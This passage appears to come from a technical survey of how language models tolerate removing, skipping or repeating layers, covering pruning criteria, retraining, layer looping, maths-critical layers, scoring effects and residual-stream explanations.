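After retraining, the models' loss on web text rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. A retrained model could therefore score no better than chance on MMLU and still predict web text fairly well, the reverse of what happened to the compressed Llama.

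Other tests had no flat region. Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues started removing layers. They suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. They also considered whether pruning mainly hurts tasks where the model writes many tokens before it answers, but a version of MMLU in which the model first writes out its reasoning did have a flat region. The intact model scored only about 43% on that version, compared with 69% on the ordinary one, so its score had less room to fall.

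HellaSwag doesn't fit this account neatly, because Gromov and colleagues count it as a reasoning test, whereas Sun and colleagues use it as their example of a task that needs little reasoning and is little affected by rearranging layers. The two groups altered different parts of the models and used models of different sizes, which may explain why their results differ. In any case, labels such as "reasoning" only roughly predict which benchmark scores pruning will lower, a question that later studies have examined in more detail.

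### What retraining repairs

Gromov et al. retrained their models only briefly, a step they call healing. They trained small add-on matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text and left the original weights fixed. This improved MMLU scores only modestly but restored much of the model's ability to predict text.

Healing also made the choice of layers less important. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the last one, regardless of angular distance. Before healing, this did far more damage than removing the block with the smallest angular distance. After healing, the two methods performed almost equally well. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the network meet and adds little new knowledge. If so, the damage comes more from giving the next layer unfamiliar input than from losing what the removed layers computed.

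*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3 8B. A new method for choosing which layers to remove did about as well as cosine similarity when a quarter of the layers were removed and the model was retrained. When half were removed, the new method still did better after retraining. The retraining used each benchmark's own training questions, so some of the recovery may come from task-specific training.

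Retraining does not always restore the performance lost to pruning. Men and colleagues replaced the nine layers they had removed from Llama 2 7B with small MLPs and trained the result on 50 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Gromov's group used. The average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, well below the original 47.8, and the XSum score recovered only to 4.9.

Sun and colleagues skipped some of the layers of Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned all its weights on the ARC training questions. The fine-tuning helped when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers and hurt when they had skipped more. ARC has a small training set, so the badly damaged models may have fitted those questions without recovering more general abilities.

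### The easiest layers to remove are not at the centre

Pruning methods usually select layers well past the middle of the stack. Counting from 0, Men and colleagues removed layers 21 to 29 of Llama 2 7B, whose last layer is 31, and layers 26 to 35 of the 13B version, whose last layer is 39. They removed almost the same layers from two Baichuan 2 models, which are trained largely on Chinese text. Although they ranked layers individually, the layers they removed were consecutive in every model.

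Gromov and colleagues found the same general pattern. Angular distances were smallest between deep layers, except that blocks containing the last layer had some of the largest. The Qwen models were unusual in also having a few early blocks that barely changed the direction of the residual stream.

Sun's group could not have found this band, because they always centred their blocks on the middle. The five layers they skipped around layer 16 of Llama 2 7B include none of the nine that Men and colleagues removed from the same model. The model tolerates both gaps, but the two experiments used different benchmarks, so they don't show which gap does less harm.

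Both pruning criteria measure how little a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, which may differ from how little the model needs the layer. However, Men and colleagues compared their score with the rise in perplexity after deleting single layers, and found that the two tended to go together. Late layers are also easier to remove partly because of their position. As Gromov and colleagues reasoned before running their experiments, deleting an early layer changes the input to every layer after it, while deleting a late one affects only a few.

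The last layer is different. Men and colleagues found that deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Almost all of the increase came from removing its MLP, since deleting only the attention sublayer left perplexity at 7.65. They suggest that this MLP is part of the final step that turns the residual stream into a prediction.

### Running a block of layers twice

If a model can do without some of its middle layers, it may also tolerate running them more than once. In mid-2024, the developer David Noel Ng built a model from Qwen2-72B by running a block of seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights. The model reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how he did this.

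This may seem to contradict the failure of copied centre layers, but the two changes are quite different. Take the seven layers from 13 to 19 in Llama 2 7B. Replacing them with copies gives

12, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16, 20

while running the block twice gives

12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20.

The first model replaces six of the seven layers with copies of layer 16, so that layer runs seven times in a row. The second keeps all seven layers and runs the whole block twice in the usual order. Only the first tests whether one layer can replace its neighbours.

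A second pass can still push the stream too far. Write $g(x) = x + F(x)$ for the whole block, where $F(x)$ is everything it adds. Two passes give

$$x + F(x) + F\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

If a repeated block adds much the same thing the second time, the next layer receives about twice the usual addition. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that plain repetition usually lowers accuracy. In one test, running the block six times cut the average score on 16 tasks by 17.7 percentage points. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looped every possible block in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a loop count of three. Every looped version scored below the original model on WinoGrande, and some scored close to chance. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating layers two or three times left Llama 2 7B below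 its normal performance.

### Smaller steps give small gains

Chen and colleagues avoid the overshoot by taking $K$ smaller steps:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}F(x_k)$$

If $F$ stayed constant along the way, $K$ of these steps would end exactly where one normal pass does, so any difference must come from recomputing the block's contribution as the residual stream changes. The method then blends the result with the block's normal output, which keeps the input to the later layers closer to what they received in training.

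Looping the middle four layers in this way improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 2.0 points on the 448-question version of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The GPQA gain amounts to nine more correct answers. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 changed by 0.3 points or less, and six got worse.

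Chen and colleagues present the method as a single fixed recipe, but their main table reports the best configuration for each model family, so the larger gains may partly reflect selection. Their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is more convincing because they chose the layers before seeing any scores. The model improved on all eight accuracy benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The effect of looping depended on the size and position of the block. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, looping four middle layers raised the average score by 0.55 points, while looping six lowered it by 0.82 and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. Across models, the best block to loop was usually around 45–60% of the way through the stack, earlier than the layers that pruning methods tend to remove.

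Lys and colleagues used a similar remedy, averaging the block's normal output with the outputs of the extra passes. They used WinoGrande to choose each model's block and kept the same block for the other tests. These blocks were at about 40–60% of the model's depth. Gemma 2 2B's score rose from 68.8% to 69.5% on WinoGrande, from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K and from 53.9% to 54.5% on MMLU. Results for Llama 3 8B were mixed, with a small gain on HellaSwag and a small loss on MMLU.

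These gains are smaller than the margins of error that Lys and colleagues give for the individual scores. Both versions of a model answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question could be more precise, but the paper does not report this comparison. As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced the effect of the loop with random noise of the same size. The noise did worse than looping and often lowered the score, which suggests that the extra passes do more than perturb the model at random.

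Ng's models are harder to reconcile with this, because they improve when layers are simply repeated, without smaller steps or averaging. In a follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng tested the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B with every possible block repeated, using 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about emotions in social situations. Repeating the best block, which had 11 layers, raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 from about 0.88 and the emotion score by 0.09 from about 0.74.

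With so few questions and so many candidates, luck probably contributed to the winner's score. Ng therefore retested 397 arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Among the arrangements with the best trade-off between size and score, the arithmetic gain was at most 0.03, but the gain on emotions was still 0.09 to 0.10.

The retest gives little support to Ng's belief that the middle layers form circuits that have to run as a unit, and that layers 30 to 34 carry out a complete reasoning operation. Repeating layer 33 alone produced over 90% of the emotion gain from the best block on the list, which repeated eight layers.

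Plain repetition might have worked for Ng and not for the other groups because Ng's models were much larger, because the block ran only twice, or because the gains are for the best of a great many candidates. These experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

Repeating parts of the model outside the middle can also help. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found that repeating the initial attention sublayers once or twice often improved performance considerably, with or without fine-tuning.

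### Is the extra computation worth it?

Running $m$ of a model's $N$ layers a second time multiplies the computation per token by about $(N+m)/N$, so a looped model that beats the original may still be a poor use of computing power. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, compared looped models with two stricter baselines. The first was a twin given the same training without the loop. The second was the best result an unlooped model could reach with the same computation per problem, for example by writing longer answers.

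They mainly studied Qwen3.5 models that learned to use a loop during a short period of further training. Only the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, beat both baselines. Its average on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, was 48.3%, compared with 44.2% for its twin. It also stayed ahead, by 48.0% to 45.1%, when the unlooped model could use as much computation. For the larger models, the loop made no significant difference:

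| Model | Twin without the loop | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Part of the small model's gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit. A simple rule that cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer raised the unlooped version's score to about 54%, more than the loop alone did. When both versions used the rule, the looped one scored 57.3% and the unlooped one 54.8%, so the loop did more than help the model finish.

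The larger models could have been too good at these tests to show any gain. To check, Sukthanker and Cameron trained the 4B model for longer and added harder tests, on which the 9B model scored 6 to 13 points higher. From that gap, they estimated that the loop would need to add about 2.5 points to match the gain from using the same extra computation in a larger model. They measured an effect of zero, plus or minus 1.1 points. They do not know why the 0.8B model benefits when the 4B model does not.

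After about half a billion tokens of further pretraining, the looped models predicted text slightly better than their twins. But they never caught up with an unlooped model given the same amount of training computation within the 5.2 billion tokens that Sukthanker and Cameron had the compute for. Models that learn a loop over hundreds of billions of tokens do benefit from it, so this result applies only to loops added to an already trained model with little further training.

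Sukthanker and Cameron also ran nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B a second time without further training, the setting closest to that of Chen, Lys and Ng. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither gain is statistically significant. Qwen3-14B, a larger model without the loop, scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and takes about 1.3 times as long as the looped model. Looping was therefore an inefficient way to improve the model, but it did no measurable harm, which is evidence that the model is robust to repeating a quarter of its layers.

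## Does the robustness hold for every task?

The robustness does not hold for every task. In the same model, a middle layer can matter little for trivia questions and be essential for arithmetic. Measured robustness also depends on how researchers score answers and choose which layers to remove.

### Layers that maths depends on

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted each layer in turn from Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers). They tested the altered models on maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, and on questions about isolated facts from TriviaQA.

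For maths, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama stood out (counting from 0). Removing any one of them lowered maths accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10–30%. Factual recall was therefore more robust than maths, though a 30% loss is still substantial.

At two of the critical layers, layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, removing either the attention sublayer or the MLP did part of the damage. At another, layer 18 of Llama, removing the MLP did nearly all of it.

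Nepal and colleagues compared each base model with three versions that had received more training, one to follow instructions, one on a stronger model's solutions (distillation), and one by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Largely the same layers were critical in all of them, for both easy and hard problems. The researchers infer that pretraining establishes the dependence on these layers and later training builds on it.

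Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree, concluding in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. Their deletion results for Llama 3.1 8B support only a weak version of this claim. The distilled model's performance fell slightly less than the base model's when a deep layer was removed, but both models' GSM8K scores could drop by 60 points or more without an early or middle layer.

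It is much less clear why these layers matter. Nepal's group clustered the residual stream vectors for the tokens of a long prompt after each layer, and compared the clusters with those after the first layer. On maths problems, the grouping changed sharply between layers 13 and 18 in Llama and between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen, the ranges containing the critical layers. It changed little on trivia questions. The group suggests that these layers relate different types of token, such as numbers and operators. They call the analysis exploratory, and it used only one prompt per task.

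### What the damaged models get wrong

In a later paper, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, the same research group looked more closely at the errors (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They removed single layers from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested them on GSM8K, the summarisation test XSUM, and HumanEval+, in which the model writes short Python functions that are then run to see whether they work.

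Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and HumanEval+, and the depth of these layers varied between models and tasks. XSUM scores stayed mostly stable, except when removing a layer left the model unable to write properly. Some layers mattered very little, including early layers in Qwen and some deeper layers in Llama.

A model that gets stuck repeating itself will fail at maths whatever its other abilities, so Shrestha and colleagues measured how repetitive the answers were. Repetition explained some failures, such as those of Qwen without layer 2, but the text remained largely fluent near the sharpest drops in Qwen's and Llama's scores. Mistral without layer 24 kept its scores but went on rambling after it had given a valid answer.

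The fluent failures often contained elementary mistakes. In one example, a pruned model correctly set up the multiplication of 32 chickens by 6 eggs but got 364. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got that wrong too. Similarly, in an example from Nepal and colleagues, Qwen without layer 23 set up the division of 120 by 0.4 correctly but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300.

In code, the damaged models often failed to match brackets, for instance closing a square bracket with a round one. These errors rose sharply in Qwen when layer 23, which was also critical for maths, was missing, so calling it a mathematical reasoning layer would be too narrow.

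Calculation errors account for only some of the failures, though. Shrestha's group also removed seven layers from Qwen and retrained it on answers written by the intact model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from each model. The number with only logic errors was 67 for the intact model and 66 for the pruned one, while the number with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. The group concludes that calculation accounts for a larger share of failures after pruning.

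That is true of each type's share of the errors, but the pruned model got about 71% of the problems wrong, compared with 11% for the intact model. As a percentage of all problems, logic errors rose from roughly 7% to 47%, and calculation errors from 1.5% to 16%. Logic errors therefore made up about two thirds of the additional failures.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The way a test is scored can change which layers seem to matter. Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in three ways. Two of the methods compare the likelihoods the model gives to the possible answers, and with these only the earliest layers seemed important. In the third, the model writes until it reaches a final answer, and deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in the score.

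Other tests scored by likelihood gave similar results. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late layer had a negligible effect and sometimes raised it slightly. When the model had to find the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered the score by up to 80 points, and removing a later layer hardly changed it. Even on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, the largest drop in ordinary accuracy was about 6 points, although the drops extended into the middle layers.

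Removing a layer could do much more damage on GSM8K, for which the models wrote out their solutions. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 caused some of the largest drops, of more than 50 points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last layer, but the other two are well inside the network.

Deleting a layer is less likely to cause errors under likelihood scoring than in text generation, because the right answer only has to score higher than a few alternatives. Suppose the intact model gives four options logits of 6, 3, 2 and 1. If deleting a layer shrinks the right option's lead from 3 to 0.5, the answer still counts as correct. When the model generates text, the right token competes with the whole vocabulary. Many experiments also sample each token according to its probability, as Nepal and colleagues did, so a smaller lead causes more errors even if the top prediction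 stays the same.

Small errors can also compound over a long answer. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and one wrong token ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer with $n$ tokens is

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^n$$

A deletion that raises the error rate per token from 0.1% to 1% would barely show on a one-token test, but it would cut accuracy on a 200-token answer from about 82% ($0.999^{200}$) to about 13% ($0.99^{200}$).

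The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error makes the answer wrong. In real solutions, many words could be different without harm, and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. If only 20 of the 200 tokens had to be exactly right, accuracy at $p = 0.99$ would still be about 82%. The formula shows how a small loss in per-token accuracy can grow over a long solution, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the total loss.

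Shrestha and colleagues tested whether compounding could explain the whole loss. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B simple problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. In one version, they checked only whether the correct digit was the model's top prediction for the next token. In the other, the model wrote a free-form answer.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next-token prediction | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
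| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| Seven layers removed, then retrained | 74% | 59% |

Accuracy on the next-token version fell by 59 points from about 96%, roughly as much as accuracy on written answers. Compounding alone would not have caused this drop, so the pruned model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic. Compounding could still matter a great deal on GSM8K, however, because a full solution there is probably much longer than these written answers.

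Shrestha and colleagues found the same kind of loss when they removed single layers from Llama. Without certain layers near the middle, the model often failed to predict the right digit. Removing roughly the same layers also lowered its GSM8K accuracy. A similar test used 200 Python expressions, each missing one closing bracket. Removing seven layers from Qwen lowered accuracy from 85% to 40%, and retraining raised it only to 49.5%.

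### The same missing layers, different scores

The measured effect of pruning depends on the benchmark. Shrestha's group removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, choosing those that changed the direction of the residual stream least, and then retrained both models on answers from the intact models. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept on each benchmark. MBPP+ is another test of writing short Python programs.

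| Benchmark | How the model answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Chooses an option | 103% | 84% |
| MMLU | Chooses an option | 98% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | Chooses an option | 83% | 85% |
| GSM8K | Writes a solution | 76% | 33% |
| XSUM | Writes a summary | 75% | 86% |
| HumanEval+ | Writes code | 63% | 28% |
| MBPP+ | Writes code | 39% | 40% |

Llama lost almost nothing on MMLU but lost most of its ability to write short programs, as measured by MBPP+. The general pattern supports the group's conclusion that multiple-choice performance is easier to recover than performance on maths and code.

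Pruning can sometimes hurt performance on multiple-choice tests too, and Qwen's MMLU score is an exception of this kind. It fell from about 74% to 40%, and guessing would give 25%. The model therefore kept only about 31% of its advantage over guessing, close to the 33% of its GSM8K score that it kept.

Summarisation isn't always robust either. When Shrestha and colleagues removed just two layers at the end of Llama's stack, the retrained model kept 87% of its score on GSM8K (maths) but only 4% of its score on XSUM (summarisation). The position of the removed layers can therefore reverse which task's score drops more.

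Pruned models recovered poorly on maths even when the group retrained all their weights on solutions to GSM8K training problems, so unsuitable retraining material was not the only cause. Llama reached at most 51.5% on the test problems, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. The group does not rule out that more extensive training could restore the missing abilities.

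### Choosing layers by accuracy

Some of the apparent fragility comes from removing the wrong layers. Gromov and colleagues, who saw HellaSwag scores fall from the first removals, chose layers by how little the residual stream changed direction. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* instead measures how much accuracy falls when each layer is missing. For layer $l$, its relevance score is

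$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\; 0)}{A - r}$$

where $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ is its accuracy without the layer, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that removing the layer reduces the model to guessing, 0 means that it makes no difference, and a negative score means that the model does better without it. The method removes the layer with the lowest score, measures all the remaining layers again, and repeats.

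With this method, Llama 3 8B stayed above 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, compared with about 79% when intact. Most of the early drop under the other criterion was therefore avoidable. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that reasoning needs every layer, but on GSM8K the performance loss was minimal only when no more than two layers were removed.

The scores also varied widely between tasks. In OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a collection of maths problems, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming tasks. Accuracy on both datasets measured whether the model correctly predicted the last token of each example, so the difference cannot come from errors building up over a long answer.

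Layer 16 of OLMo is an exception to the usual robustness of middle layers. Removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets, and accuracy fell to chance on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. A model can therefore perform well on multiple-choice tests and still depend on a particular middle layer.

Measuring the layers again after each removal matters because a layer that is dispensable in the intact model can become essential once another is gone. When the paper's method removed a quarter of Mistral 7B's layers one at a time, the model scored 44% on MathInstruct. It scored only 22% when the same number were removed all at once, based on the layers' original scores.

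### Removals that improve accuracy

Removing a layer can substantially improve accuracy on some tasks. For example, removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% but lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used such effects in *TELL-TALE* to improve models for particular tasks. Their method, TALE, repeatedly removes the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy on validation questions, and stops when accuracy falls too far.

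They report improvements across nine benchmarks and five models. In the most striking example, removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B raised its score from 39% to 59% on the GSM8K problems with more than five premises. The best layers to remove for maths were usually early or middle ones, while removing later layers helped more on knowledge tasks. These results are compatible with Nepal and colleagues' critical layers, because a model can have a few layers that are essential for a task and others that reduce its performance on that task.

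A 20-point gain is too large to be luck, because choosing the best of 32 equally good removals on 500 validation questions would typically inflate the score by no more than 4 or 5 points. But Naim and colleagues mainly scored answers that the model wrote in a prescribed format, so a removal could have helped by making the model follow the format more reliably rather than by making it better at maths.

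Some evidence suggests that format matters. On WinoGrande, the intact Llama scored only 53.8% in the written test used by Naim's group, barely above guessing, but the same model scored about 74% in Shrestha's likelihood-scored test. But Naim's group also found improvements when they scored answers by likelihood, so format cannot explain all the improvements. Separating the two effects would require checking whether the intact model's wrong answers contained faulty reasoning or just a badly presented result.

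Removing layers could still help after training on a task. Fine-tuning Llama on WinoGrande raised its score to 85.0%, and combining fine-tuning with pruning raised it to 87.4% with eight layers removed. The model therefore did not need a quarter of its layers for that task, but it may still need them for others.

One explanation for such unnecessary layers is that they serve other tasks. Naim and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer from scratch on a single task, predicting the values of linear functions from examples. Several layers were still redundant, and some made performance worse. Learning many tasks is therefore not the only reason models have unnecessary layers.

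### Redundant according to which data?

To decide which layers to prune, researchers measure the damage on sample text or questions, called calibration data. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* shows how much the choice of this data can matter. It compares three versions of Llama 3 8B, each missing a quarter of its layers. The layers to remove were always chosen by measured accuracy, but on different calibration data for each version, and the results were averaged over eight benchmarks.

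| Data used to choose the layers | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70.0% |
| Questions from all eight benchmarks | 65.0% |
| Easy science questions from ARC | 63.2% |
| Ordinary web text | 50.2% |

The web-text version chose layers by how well the model predicted the last token of each passage. It did worse than choosing layers by the direction of the residual stream, which gave about 60%. Layers that seem dispensable for predicting ordinary text can therefore be important for answering questions. This is a reason to be cautious about results measured only on ordinary text, including Lad's.

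Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that redundancy is not a fixed property of a trained model. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In one set of experiments, they chose the layers to keep perplexity low on web text, and in the other, to preserve the model's preference for the right answers to commonsense questions. They used seven search methods in each set.

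Choosing layers by perplexity mostly removed a continuous block past the middle, similar to the late layers that other pruning methods select, whereas choosing them by performance on commonsense questions removed more scattered layers.

Intact, Qwen3-8B had an average perplexity of 16 on three collections of text. After the simplest search method removed nine layers, the average was 32 if the layers were chosen by perplexity and about 54,000 if they were chosen by commonsense questions. Yet the two pruned models scored almost the same on six multiple-choice tests, averaging 54.7% and 53.3%. The intact model averaged 74.1%, and guessing would give about 37.5%. The Llama 2 7B that Men and colleagues pruned showed a much milder form of this mismatch between perplexity and multiple-choice scores.

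Kim's group conclude that the calibration setup matters more than the search method, which holds for perplexity but less clearly for accuracy. Changing the calibration setup shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.5. The search method also affected which layers were removed. In Qwen3-8B, when two methods each chose seven layers to remove while keeping perplexity low, typically only three or four of the layers were the same.

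The experiment also changed the data and the objective together, so it is unclear which caused the different patterns. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they ran each setting only once. Still, their results make it hard to defend a single ranking of layers from most to least redundant.

### What a claim of robustness has to specify

Lad's results are compatible with the finding that some layers are critical for maths, because Lad's group averaged over all kinds of token. Suppose one token in a hundred in ordinary text depends on a particular layer, and deleting that layer changes the top prediction for 80% of those tokens. Overall agreement with the intact model would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, but nearly every answer on a maths test could depend on such tokens.

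A model's robustness to losing a layer depends on the task, the scoring method and the length of the answer. On short answers scored by likelihood, most middle layers can be removed one at a time with little effect in most of the models tested, although layer 16 of OLMo is an exception. On written maths solutions, many layers can still be removed individually, but removing one critical layer can eliminate most of the model's accuracy. Shortening the answer gives errors less chance to compound, but it does not help if the missing layer was needed for a calculation such as 32 × 6 = 192.

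## Does each middle layer make only a small change?

The simplest explanation for the robustness of middle layers is that each one changes little. If the vector a layer adds is short relative to the residual stream, removing it barely changes the stream, and later layers receive nearly their usual input. An older version of this idea is based on counting the routes a signal can take through a residual network.

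### Counting the paths

Veit and colleagues derived the number of paths by expanding the network's equations. Write $f_i$ for what block $i$ adds and $y_0$ for the input. With three blocks,

$$y_3 = y_2 + f_3(y_2) = y_1 + f_2(y_1) + f_3\big(y_1 + f_2(y_1)\big), \qquad y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0)$$

The signal can go through each block or around it, so three blocks give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. Deleting $f_2$ removes only the half of the paths that go through it, whereas deleting a layer from a plain chain breaks its only path.

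"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested an image classifier with 54 blocks. Deleting ten of them left one in 1,024 of the paths through the network, yet the error rate was still only about 20%. The paper compares a residual network to an ensemble because error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted, much as an ensemble gets gradually worse when it loses members.

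But the paths are not separate networks, because the blocks are nonlinear. If the blocks were linear, $f_3(a+b)$ would equal $f_3(a) + f_3(b)$, and the output would be a sum of eight terms, one for each path. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, turns $3 + (-2)$ into 1, but applying it to 3 and −2 separately and adding the results gives 3. Deleting $f_2$ therefore also changes what $f_3$ contributes to the surviving paths. Veit's paper itself says that residual networks are not strict ensembles. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later attempts to make the idea precise, including jet expansions, a framework that breaks the computation into a sum over paths.

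The paths also differ greatly in influence. Veit's group measured this by each path's contribution to the gradient, which training uses to adjust the network's weights. The gradient is a sum of one term per path because derivatives are linear. A path's contribution shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it. More than 95% of the paths went through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 blocks, which are only 0.45% of the total.

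Deleting one block leaves intact a fraction $1 - x/n$ of the paths that go through $x$ of the $n$ blocks. In the 54-block network, about 81% of the ten-block paths survive, compared with half of the 27-block paths. Deletion mostly removes long paths, which carried little gradient. This explains the robustness better than the halving of the number of paths does, although a path's gradient is not the same as its contribution to the output.

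A bigger problem for language models is that path counting treats every layer alike, so it cannot explain why the first layer matters so much more than a middle one. To explain which layers a model can lose, we have to look at what each layer adds.

### Why a later update turns the stream less

At the start of training, every sublayer produces output of about the same size, because normalisation brings all their inputs to the same size. The stream meanwhile gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this. If $L$ layers add independent random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_L$, each of length 1, the products between different vectors average to zero, so

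$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\|\sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l\Big\|^2\right] = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\left[\|u_l\|^2\right] = L$$

The stream's length is then about $\sqrt{L}$. After 100 additions it is about 10, so the next vector is about 10% as long as the stream. After 400 additions it is about 20, so the next vector is about 5% as long.

A trained layer could make up for this by writing longer vectors. But Csordás and colleagues point out that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages this by penalizing large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the sublayers' outputs grew with depth, but more slowly than the residual stream.

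The next sublayer normalises the stream before using it, so what matters is how far an update turns the stream. For an update $u$ at right angles to the stream $h$, the angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\|u\|}{\|h\|}$$

An update perpendicular to the stream and 5% as long turns the stream by $\arctan(0.05)$, or about 2.9 degrees. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after the update is 0.9988, so the Block Influence score that Men and colleagues use for pruning would be about 0.001. A perpendicular update as long as the stream would turn it by 45 degrees. An update that points in the same direction as the stream doesn't turn it at all, whatever its length.

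Small changes from many layers can add up to a large one. Suppose each of forty layers adds a vector that is 5% as long as the original residual stream and at right angles to it. If the forty vectors are also at right angles to one another, together they turn the stream by about 18 degrees. If they all point the same way, they turn it by about 63 degrees. Removing any one of these layers may therefore do little harm, even if removing all forty makes the model fail.

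### Do the layers average out one another's errors?

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured these angles in Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. The middle layers turned it by smaller, fairly even amounts for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining tokens, mostly the first in their documents, barely changed in the middle layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

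These turns are small only compared with those in the first and last layers. Liu's group use turns of 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, to represent a typical token in the 410M model. A perpendicular update would have to be almost half as long as the stream to turn it that far. The middle layers of this small model therefore make much larger updates than the one in the 5% example.

They also used about 200 training results from Chinchilla, a family of language models of many sizes, to estimate how much loss comes from having too few layers. That part of the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

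Averaging across layers would make loss fall as $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers. Suppose each layer approximates the same overall transformation and contributes $1/\ell$ of the result. If the layers' errors are independent, the combined error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near the optimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so it shrinks as $1/\ell$.

Alternatively, the layers may follow a smooth path in small steps, so that adding layers would only make the steps finer. Liu and colleagues compared the two ideas in small residual networks without attention, which they trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When the layers of the 128-layer network were all the same, so that it followed a smooth path, the exponent rose towards 3 with enough training. When its layers were unrelated, the exponent stayed near 1 and neighbouring updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions,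 as they do in Pythia. They conclude that most layers in language models probably work by averaging.

On this account, deleting one layer removes only $1/\ell$ of an average, which fits Lad's finding that deeper models are more robust. The account fits less well with layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B, whose removal destroys most of the model's ability to do maths. Liu and colleagues allow for such cases by suggesting that layers may form groups with different functions and average only within a group. If only one layer performed a function, no other layer could then make up for its loss. They also acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same relation between loss and depth.

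### The curse of depth

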